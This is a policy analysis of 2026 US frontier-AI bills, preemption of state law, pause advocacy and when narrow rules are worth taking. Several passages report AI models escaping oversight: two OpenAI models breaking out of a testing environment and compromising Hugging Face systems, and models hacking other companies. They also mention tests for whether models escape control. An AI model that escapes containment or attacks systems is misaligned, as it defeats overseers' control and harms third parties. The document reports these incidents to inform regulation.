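On June 12, eight days after Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock complained that officials had improvised, using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process.

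The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act seems to respond to that complaint. The Commerce Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. It therefore limits a power the executive had just claimed, as well as granting one.

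A second incident came in the week the bill was introduced, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A statement in the launch release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited an escape that week as the kind of incident the bill would make public. But the bill's section on emergency orders, which provides for two kinds of order and for appeals, was probably finished before the public heard of the escape.

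Two days after the FRONTIER Act, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) described a bill only about shutdowns. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to slow, restrict or shut down a model. Defying a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the OpenAI escape and the restrictions on Fable.

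The idea was older. Zvi's *RTFB* reviewed a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that already contained emergency powers for the administration. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut models down. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test the most advanced systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes with approval that the department could even recommend nationalization to manage superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as referral to a committee on September 29, 2025. That was three weeks before the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so the statement can't have prompted the bill.

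These earlier proposals may have made congressional staff familiar with the idea of a stop power, much as failed health bills supplied parts of later ones. There is no public record of Obernolte or Trahan borrowing from the proposals. The employees' letter came a week too late to influence either July bill, but it could have influenced the Senate.

None of the House bills contains a general pause, a ban on superintelligence or Amodei's waiting period. Under Amodei's plan, a company that finished a much stronger model on January 1 could not use it to help build a successor until March or April, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could start the same day unless the Secretary had evidence of imminent catastrophe and issued an emergency order. Officials would have to discover the danger first, and METR, which evaluates AI models, warned in October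 that it wasn't confident its methods would detect a higher risk from Anthropic's models.

### Polls, incidents or lobbying?

Public support for a pause does not explain the timing of the bills well. In the spring of 2023, surveys found that between 51% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording, but Congress did nothing. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US recalls that AI safety experts dismissed those polls at the time because voters didn't care much about the issue. By June 2026, according to Elmore, Americans ranked AI danger as more important than abortion and guns. If she is right, how much people cared mattered more than how many supported a pause. Greater concern can explain why members of Congress wanted a bill, but not what they put in it.

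The polling most directly related to the bill came from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned against the June draft. Gizmodo reports that the group's survey of the sponsors' districts found that 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed their representative's efforts to weaken state laws on catastrophic risk. Few people would support weakening a law against catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh the draft's federal duties against the loss of state ones.

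Incidents fit the dates better, and the sponsors cite them. Bullock reports that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, moved Trahan to support the June draft. He credits Mythos with shifting the Overton window, and says that officials who had spent months trying to block state safety laws began to consider licensing for the most capable models. In November Jacobs complained about models that "hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. A politician persuaded by campaigners would probably also cite one, because an incident is easier to defend in public. But incidents also moved the Trump administration, which had been unsympathetic to the campaigners.

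Lobbying best explains the change in preemption. State legislators and advocacy groups objected to one clause, the sponsors narrowed it, and some objectors then endorsed the bill. This was ordinary bargaining over the bill's text and did not require a more sweeping proposal.

The calls for a pause may still have helped indirectly, since people who had heard warnings about models escaping control may have understood more quickly what the July escape meant. Nobody has tested this, and the warnings alone did not sustain official support for regulation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, but the federal government later opposed state rules. Official opinion moved towards regulation, then away from it, and then back after Mythos.

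Public alarm over AI incidents put a safety bill on the Senate's agenda, but it did not settle how strict the law should be or whether it should override state laws. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. By the next day, Gold (2026) reported disputes over how far it should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

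### The argument among AI safety advocates

Trevor Levin, who distrusts the Overton window metaphor, finds that effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. His main example of a first step that could grow was a rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models.

That rule did not last, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government's AI Safety Institute, which dates from the same period, survived under a new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the June draft would have put it in charge of licensing auditors. California's narrow law is stronger evidence for Levin. Bullock found that the June draft had taken some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from that law, less than nine months after Newsom signed it. The federal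 bill is stricter than the California law, and Congress has yet to pass it.

Levin argues that radical demands can discredit a movement, citing how often he heard people mention "bombing data centers", a reference to a 2023 essay in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. Sometimes this made milder ideas sound sensible, but often people took it as a sign that the advocates were extreme or didn't understand politics. Levin objects to demands for specific drastic actions, not to stark warnings such as the 2023 statement by AI scientists on the risk of extinction.

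In reply to Levin, one advocate said he had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None mentioned radical ideas. They complained about visitors who were uninformed or didn't understand procedure. This evidence is useful but limited, since officials who find an idea absurd may never agree to the meeting. By September 2026, the Future of Life Institute was at least able to sign a letter with respected organizations. ARI's letter to Senate leaders lists it as a signer alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026).

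Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, take the opposite view. They argued in 2023 that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly backed something weaker because they thought a stop was infeasible. Leahy and Gabe call this lying and think it is self-defeating, because politicians then hear that only a fringe wants to stop. They objected to responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and complained that Amodei had used such a policy to make a moratorium sound like the extreme end of an extreme position.

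Some commenters on their post objected that people can honestly support a second-best policy if they are open about preferring another, just as someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15. Others suspected that many of those who stayed silent didn't believe a stop was necessary, in which case urging them to speak up would not reveal a hidden majority.

Leahy and Gabe predicted that public statements from insiders would make it easier for others to speak. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this. More than 1,100 employees signed a letter in July, and within two months Amodei and rival chief executives called for a slowdown. But that summer's incidents could have prompted all of these statements, and the signatories and executives asked for pacing, not the stop that Leahy and Gabe wanted.

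Groups that make sweeping demands have also supported narrower measures. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, backed the AI Kill Switch Act along with the more moderate ARI, and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter about audits and binding standards. Advocates can therefore say openly that they want a ban and still support a narrow rule, which removes much of the conflict between Levin's advice and that of Leahy and Gabe.

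Elmore's evidence is how far opinion has moved. In 2023, the experts Elmore consulted thought extinction risk was too strange for a mass movement and a pause was technically and politically impossible. By June 2026, former senator Mitt Romney was calling that risk "our highest and most urgent national priority", and the Fable restrictions amounted to what Elmore called a "partial pause". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had once wanted to let companies "cook", endorsed an essay arguing that AI development should stop if the direst warnings were true.

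The shift is real but smaller than these examples suggest. Romney had already proposed AI safety legislation in 2024, so he was hardly a convert. The restrictions on Fable limited access to a finished model, not the training of the next one, and by November Anthropic was publicly offering a newer version. Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Elmore shows that positions once considered impossible became respectable within three years. The dates suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models did more to bring this about than PauseAI's campaigning.

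Simon Lermen worries that moderate proposals can make stronger ones look extreme. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, he describes people exploring a cave whose ceiling is starting to fall. Some want to go deeper for treasure and others want to leave. A third group suggests helmets, which makes leaving, the sensible choice, look extreme. A large rock then falls, which might have persuaded everyone to leave, but they put on helmets instead.

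Lermen offers a parable and no data, but the mechanism he describes resembles the effect in the carbon tax experiments, where a mild measure drew support away from a strong one. Responsible scaling policies fit his description, since one of their advocates called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The bills of July 2026 also seem to be mild measures of this kind, because lawmakers responded to an escaped model by proposing audits and shutdown switches.

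The evidence doesn't fit the claim that the moderate option pushed the radical one further outside the Overton window. Few members of Congress supported even a pause on data centers before the FRONTIER Act appeared, and more Democrats supported one four months later. A stricter test would be whether support for a pause falls once a moderate law passes, but Congress has not yet passed one.

### Why preemption changes the stakes

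Even a narrow federal rule can take away powers the states already use if it preempts state law, as the 1965 cigarette warning law did. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while the June federal draft would have allowed 15 days in most cases. The draft's fines would have been much larger. The limit for a violation lasting 30 days would have been $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Supporters of regulation would have had to decide whether slower reporting with larger fines was an improvement.

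The scope of the clause mattered more than these details. Roll Call reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers summarize their training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Bullock adds that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how courts would apply it. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replace only state rules on the same three subjects. The July bill comes close to that. But the June clause would have expired after three years, and the July summary mentions no expiry date, so the July bill's narrower restriction on the states may last longer.

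Defenders of preemption make two good points. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a patchwork of state rules is costly and self-defeating. King warns that contradictory state requirements could force companies to build separate products for different states.

Bullock, who wants strong regulation, agrees that the federal government can do things that states can't. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which rewards auditors who cause the least trouble, and the state has little capacity to police this. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short, general safety plan. A federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and safety plans, and Bullock thinks it needs to start building expertise now because it can't do so in the middle of a crisis.

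Preemption also makes mistakes in a federal bill harder to fix. King points out that the FRONTIER Act requires its most demanding assessments only from companies with both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A research company could spend $12 billion, sell nothing, and avoid them. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. If the bill preempts state law, states could not close these gaps, and fixing them would take the House, usually 60 senators, and the president.

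Rejecting a federal AI bill leaves the laws of California, New York and Illinois in place, so holding out sacrifices less than it did for health insurance in 1974 or tobacco in 1998. States also remain free to go further, as Illinois did when it added audits. A preemptive federal law would stop them from doing so on the subjects it covers. This is why ARI and its co-signers told the Senate in September that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Many of them badly wanted a federal law but still treated state authority as part of the minimum they would accept.

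The SAFE AI Act outline is meant to avoid trading preemption of state laws for audits. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomes the room it leaves for her own state. The outline has one Republican sponsor so far, and whether a strict bill without preemption could attract enough Republicans is unknown. Obernolte wanted preemption in return for audits, and without it he may have no reason to vote for them.

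King wrote that the FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees. In September, Trahan and Beyer pressed House leaders to act on AI at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In November, Beyer was still asking for comments on the text of the SAFE AI Act. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

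## Comparing the cases and choosing between a comprehensive AI law and narrow rules

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will again have to decide whether to seek one comprehensive AI law or pass narrow rules first. Eight earlier policy fights offer some guidance. They exclude the federal AI bills because Congress has neither passed nor clearly rejected them. The table shows the number of years from the sweeping proposal to each law.

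| Case | Sweeping proposal | Narrow alternative | What became law | Years between | Did dropped parts return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Senate bill, 1970 | Muskie's March bill | Almost all of the Senate bill, 1970 | Under 1 | Little to return, though Congress delayed the car limits |
| Health insurance | Clinton's plan, 1993 | Protection for people with existing illnesses | HIPAA, 1996; children's program, 1997; Affordable Care Act, 2010 | 3, 4 and 17 | Subsidies and a weaker employer requirement did |
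| Tobacco | McCain's bill, 1998 | Penalties for teenage smokers and an advertising campaign | State settlement, 1998; FDA authority, 2009 | Under 1, and 11 | FDA authority did; penalties for high youth smoking did not |
| Banking | Obama's reform plan, 2009 | CARD Act | CARD Act, 2009; Dodd–Frank, 2010 | About 1 to Dodd–Frank | The cap on bank size did not |
| Climate | Waxman–Markey, 2009 | Renewable electricity standard | Refrigerant law, 2020; Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 11 and 13 | Refrigerant limits did; the cap on emissions did not |
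| California | SB 1047, 2024 | None before the legislature | SB 53, 2025 | 1 | Audits did, in Illinois; the ban on releasing dangerous models did not |
| Colorado | Anti-discrimination act, 2024 | None with visible support | The 2024 act, then a narrower one, 2026 | Under 1, and 2 | The duty to look for bias has not |
| European Union | AI Act, proposed 2021 | Liability directive, proposed 2022 | AI Act, 2024, with some duties postponed in 2026 | 3 | Part of the directive did, in product liability law |

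Four of the eight sweeping proposals became law in close to their original form. That rate greatly overstates how often sweeping proposals succeed in general, because historians rarely write about the ones that die in committee. In Colorado and the EU, legislators then repealed or postponed the main duties before companies had to comply. After sweeping bills failed in Congress, it took 11 years to pass a comparable law for tobacco and 17 for health insurance, and Congress has never passed a cap on greenhouse gas emissions.

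Few of these fights included a narrow alternative that had the votes to pass. Nobody had introduced one in California, and the Republicans' small tobacco plan of 1998 would have achieved very little. The best example of a sweeping proposal crowding out a narrow rule is Clinton's health plan, which probably delayed protection for people with existing illnesses by three or four years. The renewable electricity standard and the EU's liability directive are possible examples, but both had other problems. Sweeping proposals do sometimes crowd out narrow rules, but these cases give little reason to expect it every time.

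The next table takes the claims about tactics one at a time.

| Claim | Best evidence from the cases | Cases that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| A sweeping proposal makes a moderate one look reasonable (contrast effect) | Anthropic praised SB 53 by comparing it with SB 1047 | Muskie's March bill looked weak beside its rivals; a cap on power plants alone fell short of 60 votes |
| A sweeping proposal provokes opposition | Tobacco companies that had accepted the 1997 deal spent $40 million fighting McCain's costlier version | Congress passed the refrigerant law less than two years after the Green New Deal |
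| Holding out backfires | Two liberal senators opposed Dodd–Frank as too weak, and Scott Brown won concessions for banks | Muskie refused a later deadline for carmakers and got his way |
| A narrow law relieves the pressure for more | Thirteen years passed between the children's program and the Affordable Care Act | Dodd–Frank followed the CARD Act in 14 months; Illinois required audits ten months after SB 53 |
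| A first law makes stronger ones easier (ratchet) | The 1970 Clean Air Act relied on research and state agencies that earlier laws had paid for | Congress ended many of the 2022 clean energy credits within three years |

The contrast effect has the weakest support, since Anthropic already leaned towards SB 1047 by the end. Provocation has one very clear case, but an unusual one, because the tobacco companies had already offered a deal. Campaigners who propose something sweeping before anyone has made an offer don't run quite the same risk. The relief of pressure shows up more clearly in the carbon tax experiments than in real laws, possibly partly because a weak law can fail visibly, as the 1967 air pollution act did.

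### When a narrow rule is worth taking

Five conditions seem likely to matter, and the cases support some of them better than others.

A narrow rule generally does better with its own bill, as the CARD Act did. The renewable electricity standard got its own bill only in September 2010, after Senate leaders had spent a year tying it to the cap, and the Senate ignored it. A narrow rule inside a large bill can also disappear when the sponsors trim the bill, as the whistleblower protections did when Obernolte and Trahan turned their June draft into the FRONTIER Act. Bullock had thought those protections too weak because they covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect an employee who reveals a serious danger that breaks no law. The exception is a large bill that is already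 moving. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became law quickly because legislators could add them to the AI Act.

The backers of the sweeping proposal also have to be willing to vote for the narrow rule. House progressives who had threatened to reject any health bill without a public option voted for such a bill in 2010, and the Affordable Care Act would not have passed without their votes. But opponents have less reason to offer anything bigger if they know campaigners will eventually accept the small measure. Muskie's refusal worked because the House negotiators believed he would hold to it.

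The third condition is that legislators can strengthen the rule later. Congress tightened the smoking ban on aircraft twice, and in 2010 it turned HIPAA's weak insurance rules into strong ones. But a law that is easy to strengthen may be just as easy to weaken. Democrats passed the clean energy credits with a simple majority, which was also all Republicans needed to cut them.

A narrow rule should also leave other governments free to act. The 1965 cigarette warning law kept states from regulating cigarette advertising for 44 years. California's AI law left Illinois free to add audits. Congress can tighten a national rule itself, as it did for cars in 1970, but that took extraordinary circumstances.

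Finally, public attention to a crisis or scandal matters more for sweeping laws than for narrow ones. HIPAA, SB 53 and the refrigerant law all passed without a crisis, while the Clean Air Act and Dodd–Frank would have been much weaker or would have failed without one. Attention did help the CARD Act, which stalled in 2008 and got 90 Senate votes in 2009. It doesn't always help, since the BP oil spill did not save the climate bill. A crisis should mainly raise a campaigner's estimate of the comprehensive law's chances, and she doesn't have to wait for one to pursue a narrow rule.

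### A simple decision rule

Suppose a campaigner can get a narrow rule now, and expects one chance at a comprehensive law in two years. She counts the benefits over ten years. The narrow rule is worth N a year. The comprehensive law is worth C a year, including everything the narrow rule would do. It passes with probability h, or h − d if the narrow rule passes first.

If she acts first, she gets N in each of the first two years. In the remaining eight she gets C with probability h − d, and keeps N otherwise. Her expected total is

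2N + 8(h − d)C + 8(1 − h + d)N.

If she holds out, she gets nothing for two years and then C with probability h, for a total of 8hC. Subtracting one from the other, acting first is better when

2N + 8(1 − h)N > 8d(C − N).

The left side is what she gains from the narrow rule, which is two early years plus some protection if the comprehensive law fails. The right side is what she loses by making the comprehensive law less likely.

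Suppose N is 1 and C is 4, so the right side is 24d. If h is 0.3, the left side is 2 + 5.6 = 7.6, and acting first is better unless d is above 0.32. But a 30% chance can't fall by more than 30 points, so acting first is better even if it eliminates the larger law's chance of passing. If h is 0.6, the left side is 5.2, and acting first is better only if d is below about 0.22.

These numbers are all invented, and nobody has measured d for any real law. The arithmetic is useful for finding out which guesses matter. One that matters a lot is the implicit assumption that a campaigner who waits loses the narrow rule for good. If she could still get it after the comprehensive law failed, she would lose only the two early years by waiting, and the condition would become 2N > 8d(C − N).

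| Chance of the comprehensive law (h) | Act first if d is below, when waiting loses the narrow rule | Act first if d is below, when the narrow rule stays available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Any possible value | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

After a sweeping proposal fails, narrower rules have sometimes passed soon and sometimes taken much longer. Congress passed HIPAA two years after Clinton's health plan failed, so the failure had not ruled out that narrower law. After McCain's tobacco bill failed, health groups waited 11 years for the FDA to gain authority over tobacco.

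The cases suggest that d is often small. Neither the 1967 air pollution act nor the CARD Act visibly reduced the chance of the larger law that followed. If carrying out a first law trains staff and produces evidence, d could even be negative, in which case acting first is always better. The carbon tax experiments can't be used to estimate d because they measured support for a policy, not its chance of passing.

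Campaigners are more likely to misjudge h. The unions in 1974 correctly predicted a more liberal Congress but overestimated their chance of a law because they overlooked the veto. The record for federal AI laws is discouraging. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected AI bills in Congress, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted.

The rule's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It adds up years of protection as if a better year later could make up for a bad one, which isn't true of a catastrophe. If the narrow rule would have prevented the catastrophe, those two early years are worth far more than 2N. If only the comprehensive law would have prevented it, N is close to zero for the risk that matters most, and even a small d is too large to accept.

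The rule also assumes that a law works as intended once it has passed, and keeps working, but Colorado's act never took effect. Amodei gives another reason to doubt early laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected dangerous models but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law at that time could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. On that view, C grows as people learn more, which favors a modest law first. Amodei runs a company that such a law would have regulated, but the EU's trouble in writing standards for high-risk systems suggests he has a point.

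### Incident reporting and outside audits

Incident reporting is the easiest choice. Three states already require it, and supporters of much stronger laws will vote for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Unlike California's law, the act would count theft of a model or loss of control over it as a critical incident even if nobody got hurt. The public could also submit reports.

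Reporting prevents very little by itself, so N is small. But d is probably small too, since a senator who wants the power to stop dangerous models won't think a reporting duty settles the matter. The reports might even raise h, because each one gives legislators something specific to respond to. Amodei says Anthropic planned this, backing disclosure laws first so that the evidence could shape stricter ones, and by June 2026 he thought it was time for the stricter laws. He wrote that after the first laws had passed, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than a document from 2024 would be.

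Outside audits are also worth taking now, although their value depends much more on the details. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would pay its own auditor, but neither could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures were adequate. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the company ignored.

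The same bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Bullock thinks little besides the distant threat of lawsuits would discourage companies in Illinois from hiring lenient auditors. The FRONTIER Act would replace that threat with the threat of losing a license, so it would work only if the official in charge was willing to revoke one.

The bill's timetable has a gap too. The compliance audits would start a year after the law passed, but the duty to hire a verifier would start only a year after the government first licensed a verifier that could take on a client. If the government never licensed one, the duty would never start. Limits on bankers' bonuses have similarly been stalled since 2011 because regulators haven't written them. Setting a fixed date for some outside body to do the verification would close the gap.

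### Licensing

Licensing, which requires a company to get official approval before it releases a model, is closer to a comprehensive law than to a narrow rule. Amodei's June version would require outside tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tends to escape control, and whether it can speed up AI research in ways that make the other dangers worse. The government could then block the release. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

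There is not yet a body of examiners to do this work. According to Bullock, officials in the Trump administration considered mandatory approval before release, but the White House's order set up a voluntary testing program under the National Security Agency. Licensing is also the measure whose weak version is most likely to crowd out a strong one, because both answer the same demand. In the bargaining model, an early step along the same line limits how far the next one can go. Campaigners have a fair case for opposing a licensing rule that would approve nearly every model, and for seeking reporting and audit rules in the meantime, since those would train the examiners.

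The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model unless it files a yearly statement listing its owners and contacts and pays a fee. The filing involves no safety test, but Congress could add one in a later law. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which a company spending billions on AI would hardly notice.

### A federal law with preemption

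The value of a federal law that overrides state laws is what it adds minus what it removes. Suppose a narrow federal law is worth 1 a year but ends state rules worth 0.5, so N is only 0.5, while the comprehensive law would leave state rules in place, so C is still 4. With h at 0.3, the left side of the inequality falls from 7.6 to 3.8 and the right side becomes 28d. Acting first is then better only if d is below about 0.14. If the state rules are worth more than the narrow federal law, N is negative and campaigners should reject that law, unless they think it would make a better one much more likely.

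Bullock adds a drawback that this example leaves out: preemption would also block state laws that don't exist yet. He expects states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, so the June draft could have locked in a 2026 framework for much longer than its drafters intended. He still saw value in a federal framework, even if officials neglected it at first, because it would give them legal powers to use once they became more worried.

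In June OpenAI published a plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. One of its three proposals, "reverse federalism", would have Congress copy the main state laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan specified the preemption of state laws more fully than the thresholds, the measurement of risk or the choice of assessors. Campaigners should be wary of that imbalance in any bill, because it would restrict states from the first day but leave the restrictions on companies dependent on decisions that nobody had made.

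Supporters of regulation can bargain hard here, because refusing leaves the state laws in force. They may also get a better offer soon. Targeted News Service reported that on November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. Democrats, who have been warier of preemption, will control both chambers from January. Hope for a strong federal law has therefore risen, but perhaps not by much, because a Republican president could still veto what they pass.

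Bullock would accept preemption limited to the subjects that the federal law covers, which is a reasonable concession in exchange for good audits, but a vaguer clause would not be.

### A conditional pause

A conditional pause, unlike a general one, stops work only when a specified event occurs. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are an example. They would take effect as soon as the company received them and would cover both internal use and public release of a model. An order could also apply to a single use or group of users, so officials could more easily issue one early.

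A conditional pause meets most of the conditions. It has its own bill, Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which groups that want a full ban support, and the incidents of 2026 have kept attention on the subject. It can start without detailed technical standards, which is also why the EU's bans took effect on time. Its weakness is that officials have to know about the danger. Incident reports would help, as would the FRONTIER Act's requirement that verifiers tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

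The orders would also lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acted again, so the company could wait for an order to expire while the government had to keep proving its case. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI, which would reverse this by making the wait automatic for every much stronger model. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that a 14-day version of the limit already operates inside Anthropic, but Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside the company.

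Campaigners for a general pause have reason to hesitate over supporting an emergency power, since it could look like a complete answer to their demand. The carbon tax experiments suggest that being frank about the limits of the milder measure could reduce this risk. Campaigners could back emergency orders while saying publicly that these cover only dangers officials have already found. That seems better than refusing to support the orders, because a pause law is unlikely to pass soon and a catastrophe in the meantime might be permanent.

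### Keeping a narrow law open to strengthening

A review date can help or hurt supporters of regulation, depending on what expires if Congress does nothing. If the companies' duties expire, supporters have to persuade Congress to pass them again, but if the preemption expires, the companies have to ask for a renewal and supporters can demand something in return. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the June draft's three-year limit on preemption. Supporters should try to restore that limit and ask for an expiry date on any concession to industry, like the one Colorado set for its 60-day correction period.

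Thresholds need to move in both directions. The FRONTIER Act would make the official in charge review its thresholds at least every two years in light of advances in algorithms and hardware, but the official could only raise them. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and would fall outside the law, although it would be just as dangerous. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would fix this. The minimum requirements for companies' safety plans are better designed, since the official must review them every year and can tighten them.

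Federal minimum standards let states go further, as the SAFE AI Act outline would. Critics of the June draft complained that it would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared the draft's joint state and federal enforcement to the Clean Air Act. The July bill keeps joint enforcement, so a state attorney general could receive companies' reports and sue them. But the Clean Air Act also lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants, while the FRONTIER Act would not let states add duties on transparency, audits or incident reports.

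If Congress insists on a ceiling, it matters when state duties end and federal ones begin. The supporters' statements on Capitol Releases include a request that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a year after enactment to publish their safety plans. If state duties ended at enactment, companies would have no legal duty to publish or follow a safety plan during that year.
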